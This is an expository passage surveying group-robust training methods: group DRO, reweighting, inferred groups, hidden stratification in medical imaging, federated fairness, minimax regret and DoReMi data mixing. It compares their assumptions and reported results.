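Average-loss training reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA, so without group labels all three methods did worse than the method they were meant to improve on. The comparison is slightly unfair because Liu and colleagues had tuned average-loss training for the worst group too. Choosing by average accuracy tends to select weaker regularization and longer training, which let a model memorize the exceptions to the spurious clue. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) also reports that on CelebA, many methods that infer the groups do worse than average-loss training when training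 is stopped based on average accuracy.

Liu and colleagues did not run this test on group DRO. But its worst-group accuracy also declines after an early peak, and Izmailov and colleagues used group-labeled held-out data to decide when to stop training. Group DRO may therefore need group labels on held-out data as well as on the training data.

The held-out set can be fairly small. Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 held-out pictures, but with half as many it fell to 76.0%. Sixty pictures is only 15 per group on average, and an accuracy of 85% measured on 15 pictures has a standard error of about nine points. Anyone who compares dozens of models this way will often pick one that scored well by chance.

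*ShakyPrepend* (2026), a paper on learning for many groups at once, recommends choosing a model by its worst-group score only when there is enough held-out data. Otherwise, it often recommends using the overall loss, which is less noisy. This is little help to a developer who has a small group and a spurious correlation, because the worst-group score is too noisy and the overall score favors the wrong model.

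### Equal weights are a guess

Defenders of group DRO can reply that the simpler methods need group labels too. Balancing usually needs one for every training example. Last-layer retraining needs labels for the held-out data, and so did Tan and colleagues, because they chose their strong average-loss baseline by its accuracy on each group. Balancing also gives every group the same weight, which may not match the weights that group DRO searches for.

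Weighting the groups equally, as resampling does, is often a good guess. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) built four datasets with a spurious correlation and tested the models on data in which all combinations of label and attributes were equally common. Resampling and group DRO gave similar results across many ways of defining the groups. To explain this, they calculated how closely each method could match the test data by reweighting the groups, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and the original training data scored 0.527. With groups based on the label and the spurious attribute, equal weights and the best possible weights both scored 0.113. When half of the group labels were unreliable, equal weights scored 0.189, while the best possible weights would have scored 0.118.

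In other cases, probably including MultiNLI, equal group weights are a worse guess. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) found unequal group weights that improved worst-group accuracy.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, show why the best weights depend on the amount of data. In their example, two groups follow the same linear pattern, but one group's values are higher by a constant $\Delta$. One group has a share $p_{\text{tr}}$ of the training data and will have a share $p_{\text{te}}$ of the cases in use. For a large enough sample of $n$ examples, the weight that gives this group the lowest expected loss over the mixture in use is about

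$$p^* = \frac{p_{\text{te}} + \eta\, p_{\text{tr}}}{1+\eta}, \qquad \eta = \frac{\sigma^2 k}{n\,\Delta^2\, p_{\text{tr}}(1-p_{\text{tr}})},$$

where $k$ is the number of parameters and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the training data and will make up half of the cases in use, with 50 parameters and $\sigma = \Delta = 1$. Balancing gives it a weight of 0.5. With 100,000 examples that is almost exactly right, but with 1,000 the best weight is 0.36, because a higher one makes the model depend too much on the peculiarities of 100 examples.

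This is an argument against equal weights, but not for group DRO, because group DRO's allowance for small groups moves the weights in the opposite direction. The formula also minimizes an average over the future mixture, not the worst-group loss. Holstege and colleagues also searched for better weights when retraining the last layer of neural networks, for balancing methods and for group DRO. The search generally improved worst-group accuracy and made the most difference when the training set or the smallest group was small.

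## What happens when the groups are the wrong ones?

Group DRO, balancing and last-layer retraining all need a list of groups. Developers usually choose the groups from recorded attributes such as sex, age or hospital, which may have little to do with why the model makes mistakes. Alloula and colleagues describe a model for diagnosing chest X-rays that did better for one sex than the other. Balancing the data by sex did not help, nor did altering the parts of the images that differ between men and women. Later work found that men and women in the data had different proportions of chest drains and ECG wires, which the model treated as signs of disease. Once researchers balanced the test data for these objects, the model did equally well for both sexes.

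### Grouping by the visible difference

Alloula and colleagues built their four datasets to reproduce this situation. In each one, a misleading clue predicted the label more reliably in one visible group than in the other.

| Task | Clue | Visible groups |
|---|---|---|
| Is a handwritten digit even or odd? | Color of the background | Color of the digit |
| Does an X-ray show fluid around the lungs? | Pacemaker | Sex |
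| Is a person blond? | Perceived gender | Smiling or not |
| Is a comment toxic? | Mention of gender | Mention of religion |

In the training data, the clue agreed with the label for 95% of the examples in one visible group and 80% in the other. In the test data it agreed half the time in both, so it was useless there. Alloula and colleagues trained 306 models, using average-loss training and four methods meant to help badly served groups: group DRO, resampling, giving each group its own last layer, and training the network to represent the groups in the same way. For each method, they tried at least a dozen ways of dividing the same data into groups.

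On held-out data with the same bias as the training data, average-loss training left accuracy gaps between the visible groups, ranging from 3 points on the faces to 12 points on the X-rays. A developer who noticed such a gap would probably apply group DRO or resampling to the visible groups. But using the visible groups worsened overall performance on the test data in 10 of the 16 combinations of method and dataset. Alloula and colleagues report no effect in four more and do not account for the other two.

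The next table shows test accuracy averaged over the four datasets. Every row except the first is also averaged over group DRO and resampling.

| Groups used in training | Accuracy in the worse-served visible group | Gap between the visible groups |
|---|---|---|
| None (average-loss training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Visible group | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
| Clue and label | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
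| Clue, label and visible group | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Grouping by the visible difference did no better than grouping at random. The drop from 70.5% to 69.4% is smaller than the variation between runs, so it is only weak evidence of harm on this measure, but there was clearly no benefit. Grouping by clue and label raised accuracy in the worse-served visible group by more than seven points without using membership in that group. Most of that gain came from better results for both visible groups, and the rest came from a narrower gap between them.

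Group DRO on the visible groups minimizes the largest loss of any visible group only on the training data, where the clue works. However the visible groups are weighted, the clue agrees with the label for between 80% and 95% of the data, so the model keeps relying on it. Giving equal weight to four groups based on clue and label lowers the agreement to 50%, and the clue stops being useful. Four fifths of the exceptions to the clue still come from one visible group, but adding the visible group as a third attribute corrects that too.

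Alloula and colleagues argue that a grouping helps if some set of group weights can make the training data resemble the unbiased test data. The closer a grouping could bring the two, the better the test performance tended to be, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.97. These correlations are less impressive than they look, because the groupings fall mainly into two sets. Groupings that combine clue and label can bring the training data close to the test data, while the others can't bring it any closer than it already was.

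The study's design also limits its conclusions. Alloula and colleagues created the bias themselves, so they knew its cause and the exact mix of the test data, which a developer rarely does. They studied only spurious correlations, but a group can do badly for other reasons, such as having too few examples. They also tuned the training settings for average-loss training and used the same ones for every method. These settings included a small penalty on the weights, and group DRO had performed worse with that kind of penalty in earlier experiments. They advise looking for the cause of a disparity first, and leaving the training unchanged if nobody knows whether the recorded attributes have anything to do with it.

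### Wrong labels

Even when a developer has chosen the right groups, the records of who belongs to them may be wrong. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) gives several examples. Many image collections don't record race or gender, so developers use another model to predict them. Developers also use zip codes in place of income, and census data may be ten years old.

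Wrong labels mix the groups. Take the hundred people and the two models again, where model A is wrong about 10% of the large group and 60% of the small one, and model B about 20% and 30%. Suppose that only half of the people recorded as the small group really belong to it. On this recorded group, A has a loss of 0.35 and B of 0.25. B still has the lower worst-group loss, so the developer makes the same choice as with perfect labels. If the share of true members is $q$, the losses are

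$$0.10 + 0.50q \ \text{ for A} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.20 + 0.10q \ \text{ for B},$$

and B wins as long as $q$ is above a quarter. But the measured loss is wrong. A misjudges 60% of the small group, and the records show 35%.

Experiments confirm that a moderate number of wrong labels does little damage to the choice of model. Alloula and colleagues mislabeled up to half of the examples in the groups based on clue and label. Group DRO and resampling performed worse once more than 10% of the labels were wrong. At 50%, accuracy in the worse-served visible group was 74.1%, still above the 70.5% of average-loss training. The other two methods did less well and often fell below average-loss training.

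Sagawa and colleagues had run a similar test on CelebA in an appendix to their 2019 paper. In the group labels for group DRO, they replaced the person's gender with whether the person wore lipstick. They also added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses and smiling, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% for average-loss training. A result from reinforcement learning fits the same pattern. In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026), the gain from clustering people by their tastes in films shrank as more cluster labels were made random, and disappeared when all the labels were random.

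Wang, Guo and colleagues studied constraints that keep each group's results from falling too far behind the overall results, and asked what happens to the true groups if a model meets the constraints only on the recorded ones. They proved that the model can violate a true group's constraint by at most $\gamma$, the total variation distance between the true group's data and the recorded group's. If the labeling errors leave the group's size unchanged, $\gamma$ is no larger than the share of its members who have a wrong label. The same reasoning applies to worst-group error, so if the worst recorded group has an error rate of 15%, and a fifth of each true group's members have a wrong label, the true worst-group error can be as high as 35%.

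They then tested this on US census data, with groups based on race, and on credit card data from Taiwan, with groups based on education. They randomly assigned 10% to 50% of the people to a wrong group. Ordinary constrained training still met the constraints on the recorded groups, but the violations on the true groups grew as more people were misassigned, and a developer who checked only the recorded groups would not have noticed.

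Two remedies limited the violations on the true groups, on average, at every noise level. One guards against every distribution within a distance $\gamma$ of the recorded group's data. The other uses a small extra dataset with both recorded and true groups to estimate how often each kind of mix-up occurs. Both increased the overall error rate, the first generally by more because it also guards against mix-ups that never happen.

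Apart from the lipstick test, the wrong labels in these experiments were random. Real errors may follow a pattern, for instance if zip code predicts income well in suburbs but poorly in city centers. The bound of Wang, Guo and colleagues covers such cases, but the encouraging results on noise do not.

### A failing part inside a group

A group label can be correct and still too coarse. Suppose a hospital divides patients with a collapsed lung into men and women. In both groups, 80% of the patients already have a chest drain, which is the usual treatment. A model misses the collapsed lung in 5% of the patients with a drain and 45% of those without. For each sex, the rate of missed cases is then

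$$0.8 \times 5\% + 0.2 \times 45\% = 13\%.$$

Neither sex appears to be badly served, though the model misses almost half of the untreated patients. Suppose a second model misses 15% of patients whether or not they have a drain. It would be far better for the untreated patients, but its loss for each sex is 0.15 instead of 0.13, so max-min training over the two sexes would select the first model.

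*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a real case much like this one. It examined a well-known type of model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist looked through the cases the model had missed and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs had no drain. The chance that the model ranked an image with a collapsed lung above one without (its AUC) was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a drain and only 0.77 for those without. An untreated collapsed lung can be fatal, yet the overall figure mostly described patients whom doctors had already treated, because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains.

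A model can also do badly on a hidden subgroup without any misleading clue. In the same study, a model for hip fractures detected 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. Developers may not have recorded the relevant attribute, and according to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), clinically important failures often don't match the available metadata. Familiar categories may also be too broad. Alloula and colleagues cite work on clinical risk scores in which performance often varied more within four common ethnic categories than between them.

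Well-chosen groups may stop being the right ones if the mix of examples inside them changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) made this kind of change to the minority groups of Waterbirds and CelebA. Most methods then did noticeably worse on Waterbirds. On CelebA, the worst-group accuracy of one method that had done very well on the original data fell by about 34.7%.

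Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find hidden subgroups. Experts can list and label them in advance, but may not think of the one that matters. Experts can also look through the model's mistakes, as the radiologist did, but may overlook a rare pattern. An algorithm can also sort the cases into clusters. In the chest X-rays, simple clustering produced one group with many errors, where 17% of the patients had drains, and another with few errors, where 84% did. But on a set of bone X-rays, it failed to separate the subgroups that the researchers already knew about.

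### Combinations of attributes

Some failures show up only when the developer looks at two attributes together. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. A classifier accepts all the Black men and white women and rejects all the Black women and white men. It accepts half of each race and half of each gender, so it looks fair when either attribute is checked alone. If everyone deserved acceptance, the error rate would be 50% for each race and each gender, but 100% for Black women and for white men.

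The obvious solution, making every combination of attributes a group, doubles the number of groups with each added yes-or-no attribute. With $d$ attributes there are $2^d$ groups, which is 4 for two attributes, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty. If the developer also wants groups that leave some attributes open, such as women over 65 of any race, each attribute has three options (yes, no or open), and ten attributes give $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ groups, counting the whole population as one.

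With so many groups, some will have hardly any examples, which widens their generalization gaps. The worst-group score also becomes harder to interpret. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) points out that the lowest of many noisy measurements tends to be lower than the lowest of a few, even if the model serves all the groups equally well. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 80% in every group and the developer measures it on 100 cases from each. The lowest measured accuracy will be about 76% on average with 4 groups, and about 71% with 64. *Stylized Meta-Album* recommends choosing models by their average accuracy on the three worst groups, which almost always gave fairer results in its tests with 64 groups.

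Finding the worst group among all the combinations of attributes is also computationally hard. An auditor needs a rule, based on those attributes, that picks out the people for whom the model does badly. Kearns and colleagues proved that checking for such groups is equivalent to a standard learning problem that is intractable in the worst case, even for simple kinds of rules. In practice, though, ordinary methods such as regression often find good rules. Kearns and colleagues used such methods in a game in which one player improves the classifier and the other looks for the group it treats most unfairly. On a dataset about crime in American communities, they roughly equalized false alarm rates across every group that a weighted sum of 18 attributes can define, and still got a useful classifier.

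Their definition of unfairness multiplies a group's disadvantage by its share of the population, so a tiny group can't dominate. A max-min objective doesn't weight groups by size, so a tiny group can dominate it. It also can't cover every possible group, because any imperfect model has an error rate of 100% on the set of people it is wrong about. If every set of people counted as a group, all imperfect models would be equally bad, so someone has to decide which sets are meaningful.

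Still, a developer unsure how finely to divide people can probably lean towards finer groups. When Alloula and colleagues randomly split each of the four groups based on clue and label in two, accuracy in the worse-served visible group fell only from 77.9% to 77.8%. On the online comments, separating mentions of men from mentions of other genders made no significant difference either. But these changes were much smaller than going from 4 groups to 1,000. With 64 groups, Sagawa and colleagues lost almost eight points on CelebA, though the lipstick label may account for part of that.

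### Guessing the groups

If nobody has recorded the groups, an algorithm can try to infer them. Just Train Twice, for example, starts from the errors of a first model. This works if those errors come mostly from a misleading clue rather than from wrong labels or unclear images.

Just Train Twice may also need group labels to choose the final model. When Alloula and colleagues applied it to their chest X-rays and chose the model using held-out groups based on clue and label, the AUC was 0.791, compared with 0.740 for average-loss training. Without any group labels, it was 0.734. The method clearly helped without group labels only on the handwritten digits.

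The other approach finds the groups by clustering. In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) first train a model on the average loss. They then use the features from its second-to-last layer to cluster the examples within each label. Finally, they train a new model with group DRO, using the clusters as groups. They argue that this should work because the model would have to treat two subgroups alike if their features were the same, so a difference in accuracy means that their features differ in some way.

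On Waterbirds, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2%. On CelebA it reached only 53.7%, compared with 40.3% for average-loss training and 89.3% for group DRO with the true groups. It fell short because blond men made up only 14% of the cluster that best matched them, even though that cluster contained 88% of all blond men. Most of the extra weight therefore went to blond women, whom the model already classified accurately. When Sohoni and colleagues took the features from a large pretrained network instead, blond men made up 93% of the best cluster and worst-group accuracy rose to 87.3%. On the other datasets, however, the pretrained features did worse than the model's own.

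Clusters can reveal a model's weaknesses even if nobody trains on them. In a collection of skin images, they usually separated out harmless lesions that had needed a biopsy, a subgroup that was not among the labels. The model did worse on these lesions than its overall score suggested. Group DRO on the clusters did not improve the results, but a clinic would want to know about the weakness before relying on the model.

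*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) raises a problem for clustering in general. Training encourages a network to ignore differences that don't matter for the task, such as how a machine took the image, so its features may barely show the differences that cause the errors. This is compatible with Sohoni and colleagues' argument, because a slight shift in the features can change the network's answer in some cases without forming a separate cluster.

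Newer methods infer groups better, but most still need some help. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much closer an example's features are to the average of its own class than to that of the other class. It then splits the data in half by this measure and looks for features that work in both halves. Its average worst-group accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to group labels. But that access includes held-out data with group labels, which ProME uses to retrain the last layer and choose the model. Its guarantee also holds for the true groups only if the inferred halves resemble them closely enough.

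The evidence that methods can succeed without group labels is mixed. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) describes a method without group labels that performs about as well as last-layer retraining with them, and better on MultiNLI. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) also reports good results on Waterbirds without group labels, but attributes them partly to the held-out data, where the groups are fairly balanced. In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), every method in the comparison uses held-out group labels to choose the final model, even if it trains without them. This makes the comparison fair, but it also makes the methods that train without group labels seem to rely on them less than they do.

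Group labels are hard to do without because, as *ShortcutProbe* (2025) notes, held-out group labels show the developer which biases to address. A dataset can contain many patterns that predict the target label, and the data alone don't show which ones are misleading.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested several methods under harsher conditions. Most of its datasets had only 1,000 examples for training and model selection, and the smallest groups had eight examples for training and two for model selection. With two examples, a group's measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The study inferred groups by clustering heatmaps that show which parts of an image influenced the model, and this worked poorly when the features were complex or the groups were very unequal in size.

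The most consistent method in that study needs no group labels. It changes an image just enough to change the model's answer, and then an expert judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the changed image is added to the training data with its original label, so that the model learns to ignore the change. In large experiments, a second, unbiased model can take the expert's place. The method still needs knowledge from outside the data about what matters, but the expert provides it one image at a time and doesn't have to name the groups beforehand.

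### Every group above a certain size

A developer can also try to protect every group that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the population, without identifying those groups. No such group can have a higher average loss than the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest losses. Minimizing the average loss of that fraction (CVaR, which Liu and colleagues also tested) therefore lowers an upper limit on the average loss of every such group.

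The only assumption is a minimum group size, but the protection is much weaker than it sounds. Among the hundred people, model A makes 15 mistakes and model B makes 21. For $\alpha = 10\%$, the worst tenth consists entirely of mistakes under both models, so both have the maximum loss of 1. For $\alpha = 30\%$, A's loss is $15/30 = 0.5$ and B's is $21/30 = 0.7$. If every mistake counts the same, this loss is the overall error rate divided by $\alpha$, up to a maximum of 1. It can therefore never favor B, which is better for the small group but makes more mistakes in total.

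CVaR can differ more from average-loss training when the loss depends on the model's confidence, but it still did worse when Liu and colleagues tested it without group labels. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) describes a related weakness of protecting against every distribution within some distance of the training data. If the distance is large enough to cover changes in the sizes of two demographic groups, it also covers many changes unrelated to those groups, so we learn little about the groups from the worst case.

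A less sweeping option is to protect only groups that a model could identify. Wang, Guo and colleagues describe a method by Lahoti and colleagues that assumes the unknown groups are correlated with people's other attributes and with the labels. A second model can then learn which kinds of examples have high losses and give them more weight in training. The method doesn't protect a group that is correlated with neither the attributes nor the labels.

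### Phones, clusters of phones and groups of people

In federated learning, a client's loss can also be an average over different groups, even though each client's data form a group without anyone having to label them. Suppose two hospitals each treat ninety people from the large group and ten from the small one. Model A has a loss of 0.15 at both hospitals, and model B has a loss of 0.21 at both. AFL therefore picks A, even though A is wrong about 60% of the small group at each hospital. If a third hospital had more than a quarter of its patients from the small group, AFL would pick B.

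*Minimax Demographic Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2022) gives a general condition. Let $\pi_{ka}$ be the share of group $a$ among the people at client $k$. If the members of a group have similar data wherever they are, a client's loss is

$$L_k = \sum_a \pi_{ka} L_a,$$

so every mixture of clients is also a mixture of demographic groups. The reverse isn't true. However a developer mixes the first two hospitals, the small group always makes up 10%. Max-min training over clients protects the groups only against those mixtures that the clients can form. If these include the least favorable mixture of groups, a model that is max-min fair across clients is also max-min fair across groups. *Federating for Learning Group Fair Models* (2021), an earlier version of the same work, points out that this holds for every way of dividing people that meets the condition, so a diverse set of clients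 can protect groups that nobody has named.

Reducing the differences between clients is unlikely to be enough to protect demographic groups when every client serves a similar mix of people, or when group members differ from one client to the next. *GLOCALFAIR* (2024) states that AFL and q-FFL reduce the differences between clients but fail to address discrimination against demographic groups.

The developer therefore has to choose what to treat as a group. Single phones hold little data, which is one reason to pool them into clusters like the domains in *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging*. But clusters based on something unrelated to the errors may help as little as the visible groups did in Alloula and colleagues' experiments.

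When people talk about discrimination, they usually mean discrimination against demographic groups, and the members of such a group can be spread across all the clients. Training for these groups requires someone to know who belongs to which one, but federated learning is meant to keep personal data on the device. *GLOCALFAIR* divides the work between clients and server so that clients don't have to share this information. The 2022 paper also has an algorithm that targets fairness across demographic groups directly, and where its condition holds, the result is fair across clients as well. Where the condition doesn't hold, a phone whose owner belongs to a well-served group can still have the highest loss in the network.

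## What happens when the worst-off group cannot be helped much?

A phone can also have the highest loss in the network because its owner writes unpredictably, and then no choice of groups will fix it. Part of a loss is avoidable, meaning another model would remove it. The rest is irreducible because the model's inputs don't determine the answer. For example, two patients may have identical X-rays and records, yet only one relapses. If the worst-off group's loss is mostly irreducible, a worst-group objective can make the model much worse for everyone else while barely helping that group.

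Suppose a developer has two models to choose from:

| | Group 1's loss | Group 2's loss | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Model 2 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Lowest attainable for each group | 0.59 | 0.10 | | |

Max-min training picks model 2 because group 1, the worst-off group, has a loss of 0.59 under model 2 and 0.60 under model 1. Leximin also picks model 2, since it compares group 2's losses only when the worst-off groups' losses are tied. Compared with model 1, model 2 lowers group 1's loss by 0.01 and raises group 2's by 0.45. Minimizing the largest regret picks model 1 instead. A group's regret is its loss minus the lowest loss any available model could give it.

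### One noisy group

The effect is easy to calculate for linear regression with squared errors. If the inputs have the same spread in every group and suitable units, group $k$'s loss is

$$L_k(\theta) = \lVert \theta - \beta_k \rVert^2 + \sigma_k^2,$$

where $\theta$ are the model's coefficients, $\beta_k$ are the best ones for that group, and $\sigma_k^2$ is the noise that remains even with those. Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, work out when a single group takes over. If group $k$ still has the highest loss when the model uses $\beta_k$, then group DRO returns exactly $\beta_k$, whatever that does to the others.

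Suppose a model has a single coefficient, $\theta$. Group A's best value is 0 and its noise is 6, while group B's best value is 2 and its noise is 1. At $\theta = 0$ the losses are 6 for A and 5 for B. Any other value raises A's loss, so group DRO stays at 0, even though B's loss could be as low as 1. Fixed weights of 95% on A and 5% on B would give $\theta = 0.1$. This small departure from absolute priority for A would raise A's loss by only 0.01, to 6.01, and lower B's by 0.39, to 4.61.

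Wrong labels in the training data have the same effect as noise. In *Focus on the Common Good*, Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021) simulated three groups that followed the same pattern and flipped 20% of the first group's training labels. That group's loss stayed the highest, so group DRO trained on it alone, although the other two groups had clean data on the same pattern. Group DRO's worst-group loss on clean test data was 0.35. Their own method reached 0.25 by training on whichever group's examples most reduce the average loss over all groups. That method gives the worst-off group no priority, but it served that group better here because the group's own mislabeled data were the least useful for learning the shared pattern.

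### Measuring from what is possible

Agarwal and Zhang (2022) proposed minimizing the largest regret instead of the largest loss. In Mo and colleagues' account, their version starts from a single population and covers a set $\mathcal{P}$ of distributions near it:

$$\min_f \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \left[ L_P(f) - \min_{f'} L_P(f') \right].$$

Mo and colleagues use groups fixed in advance instead of nearby distributions. They first train a separate model for each group and record its loss. In each round of the main training, they compute every group's current regret, give more weight to groups with larger regret, and take a gradient step with those weights. As with group DRO, the result also covers mixtures of the groups, since a mixture's regret never exceeds the largest regret among its groups. This holds because no model can do better on a mixture than the groups' own best models do on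 their parts of it.

In the regression example, the noise cancels and the solution is halfway between the two groups' best coefficients, at $\theta = 1$. Both groups then have a regret of 1, and their losses are 7 and 2. With more groups and coefficients, the solution is the center of the smallest ball that contains every group's best coefficients, so no single group can determine it unless all the groups have the same best coefficients.

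The choice of baseline can determine which model a method returns. An older method, which Mo and colleagues trace to Meinshausen, measures each group's improvement over a model whose coefficients are all zero, and maximizes the smallest improvement. If one group's outcomes have no linear relation to the inputs, no linear model can improve on the zero model for that group, so the method returns the zero model for everyone.

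Estimating the lowest attainable loss is also difficult. A group of 50 people gives a poor estimate, and a model trained only on those people will overfit, which makes the group's regret look larger than it is. With an overparameterized model, every group's lowest training loss is zero, so regret equals loss and the method becomes group DRO again unless the developer measures the lowest attainable loss on held-out data.

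### Excess loss in language models

Language models need a correction of this kind because some kinds of text are much harder to predict than others. In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren and colleagues trained models on a mixture of news and restaurant reviews and tested them on the reviews. They measured perplexity. A perplexity of 32 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely words. A model trained only on reviews reached 32, but adding nine times as much news to the training data raised the perplexity to 43.

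Worst-case training over topics was meant to close this gap, but with the ordinary loss it concentrated almost entirely on the news, because news is harder to predict even for a good model. Oren and colleagues therefore subtracted a baseline from each topic's loss. They estimated the baseline with a simple model that predicts each word from the one before. This model is far from optimal, but the correction still works if the model falls short by about the same amount on every topic. With the correction, perplexity on the reviews was 5.5 points lower than with average-loss training.

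Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used the same idea to decide how much of each kind of text should go into a large model's training data. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on the usual mixture.
2. Train a second small model with group DRO, using its excess loss over the reference model in place of its loss, and average the group weights over the whole run.
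3. Discard both small models and train the large one in the ordinary way on data mixed according to those weights.

The groups were 22 sources of text, such as Wikipedia and GitHub. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the new mixture had a lower loss on all 22, and on the worst-served source the loss fell from 1.71 to 1.46. Average accuracy on five language tasks rose by 6.5 points. The gains were smaller when Xie and colleagues used the small model's loss without subtracting the reference model's. At 1 billion parameters, however, the model trained with group DRO itself had a higher loss on every source than a model trained the ordinary way.

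Excess loss can understate regret, because the reference model may be bad too. If the reference model does worse than it could on a rare dialect, the second model can do equally badly on that dialect and have no excess loss.

Later work has been less favorable. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, compared several mixing methods on models with 160 million parameters and found that no existing one, including DoReMi, consistently beat using equal amounts of every source. They measured average perplexity, so this doesn't settle which method is best for the worst-served source, but their explanation would matter there too. DoReMi's updates in effect assume that training on one source lowers the loss only on that source, when training on code, for example, may also help with mathematics. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) adds that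 the source weights can swing widely during training, so finding a stable mixture takes a lot of data.

A 2026 survey, *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, describes methods like DoReMi as an early approach. In the newer approach, which *LinMix* (2026) also follows, developers train many small models on different data mixtures, fit a formula that predicts performance from the mixture, and choose the mixture with the best predicted performance. They usually aim for overall performance, so the objective no longer includes the worst case.

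### People whom nothing helps much

Using regret to set priorities has a moral drawback. If a group's loss is 0.59 and no available model can lower it, its regret is zero, the same as for a group that the model serves perfectly. Critics can object that this gives the lowest priority to the people with the worst prospects. What counts as attainable also depends on earlier decisions. If a clinic never ordered the blood test that would reveal a disease in one group of patients, the cases its model misses in that group look unavoidable.

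Defenders can reply that a training run only chooses among the models available. If none of those models can help some people, giving them more weight does nothing for them and hurts others. The clinic should still look at the absolute loss when it decides where to collect data, which tests to introduce and who needs another kind of help.

Minimizing the largest regret works well for models 1 and 2, where group 1 could gain only 0.01. But it can also favor the better-off group when the worst-off group has a lot to gain. Suppose model 2's losses were 0.40 for group 1 and 0.35 for group 2, and 0.40 was the lowest loss attainable for group 1. The largest regret would be 0.20 under model 1 (for group 1) and 0.25 under model 2 (for group 2). Minimizing the largest regret would still select model 1, leaving group 1 with a loss of 0.60 when 0.40 was possible.

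The same is true of the two clients in the AFL example. Client 2's labels are set by coin toss, so its loss can't fall below 0.69, while client 1's could reach zero.

| Objective | Probability for label 1 | Client 1's loss | Client 2's loss | Client 1's regret | Client 2's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Largest loss (AFL) | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
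| Largest regret | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Minimizing the largest regret gives client 2 a higher loss than minimizing the average loss does. Anyone who wants a method that protects the worst-off will find this hard to accept, but it follows from the objective, because client 1 has more to gain.

The same dispute arises over scarce resources. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (Bachmat and Livni Navon, 2026) shows that a max-min rule can give nearly all of a resource to a group about which little is known. Suppose a hospital has 100 specialist appointments for two equally large groups. Because the first group has good records, 90% of its appointments would find someone who is ill, compared with 1% in the second. A max-min rule maximizes the number of ill patients found in whichever group has fewer, so the hospital would give about 99 appointments to the second group and find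 about one ill patient in each. If it gave all 100 appointments to the first group, it would find 90.

Bachmat and Livni Navon suggest counting only the patients in each group who could have been reached if that group had received every appointment. In the example, each group then gets 50 appointments, which find about 45 patients in the first group and, on average, half a patient in the second. They argue that patients whom no allocation could reach shouldn't affect how the appointments are divided. But as with the blood test, better records might make it possible to reach those patients.

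### Ties and waste

The max-min rule depends only on the worst-off group's loss, so it would rank model 2 equal to a third model with losses of 0.59 and 0.30. Once group 1 has nearly all the weight, training does little to reduce group 2's loss.

Minimax Pareto fairness, which Martinez and colleagues proposed in 2020, rules out this kind of waste. A model is Pareto efficient if no other model lowers one group's loss without raising another's. Minimax Pareto fairness chooses the efficient model with the lowest worst-group loss. An algorithm can find this model by searching over group weights and training on the weighted average loss each time. If every weight is above zero, the model with the lowest weighted average is efficient, because lowering one group's loss without raising another's would lower the average further.

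There may still be several efficient models. With three groups, losses of 0.59, 0.30 and 0.10 and losses of 0.59, 0.20 and 0.19 could both be efficient, and leximin picks the second because its second-worst group is better off. Diana and colleagues (2021) applied leximin to the losses of groups in machine learning. *Leximax Approximations and Representative Cohort Selection* (Henzinger, Peale and colleagues, 2022) describes their method as finding the best value for the worst-off group, holding it fixed, finding the best value for the second worst-off, and so on. The algorithm runs efficiently if the developer can solve the ordinary training problems it uses as steps.

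Henzinger and colleagues study how to choose a representative panel from a pool of candidates. With 20 groups, the step for the ten worst-off must guarantee a minimum total utility for all 184,756 possible sets of ten. Their method checks only the ten groups that are currently worst off, because if these meet the minimum, every other set does too. This gives a fast exact algorithm when a group's utility is the sum of what each panel member contributes and the solution may be a lottery over panels. For a single fixed panel, they prove that the problem is intractable in the worst case.

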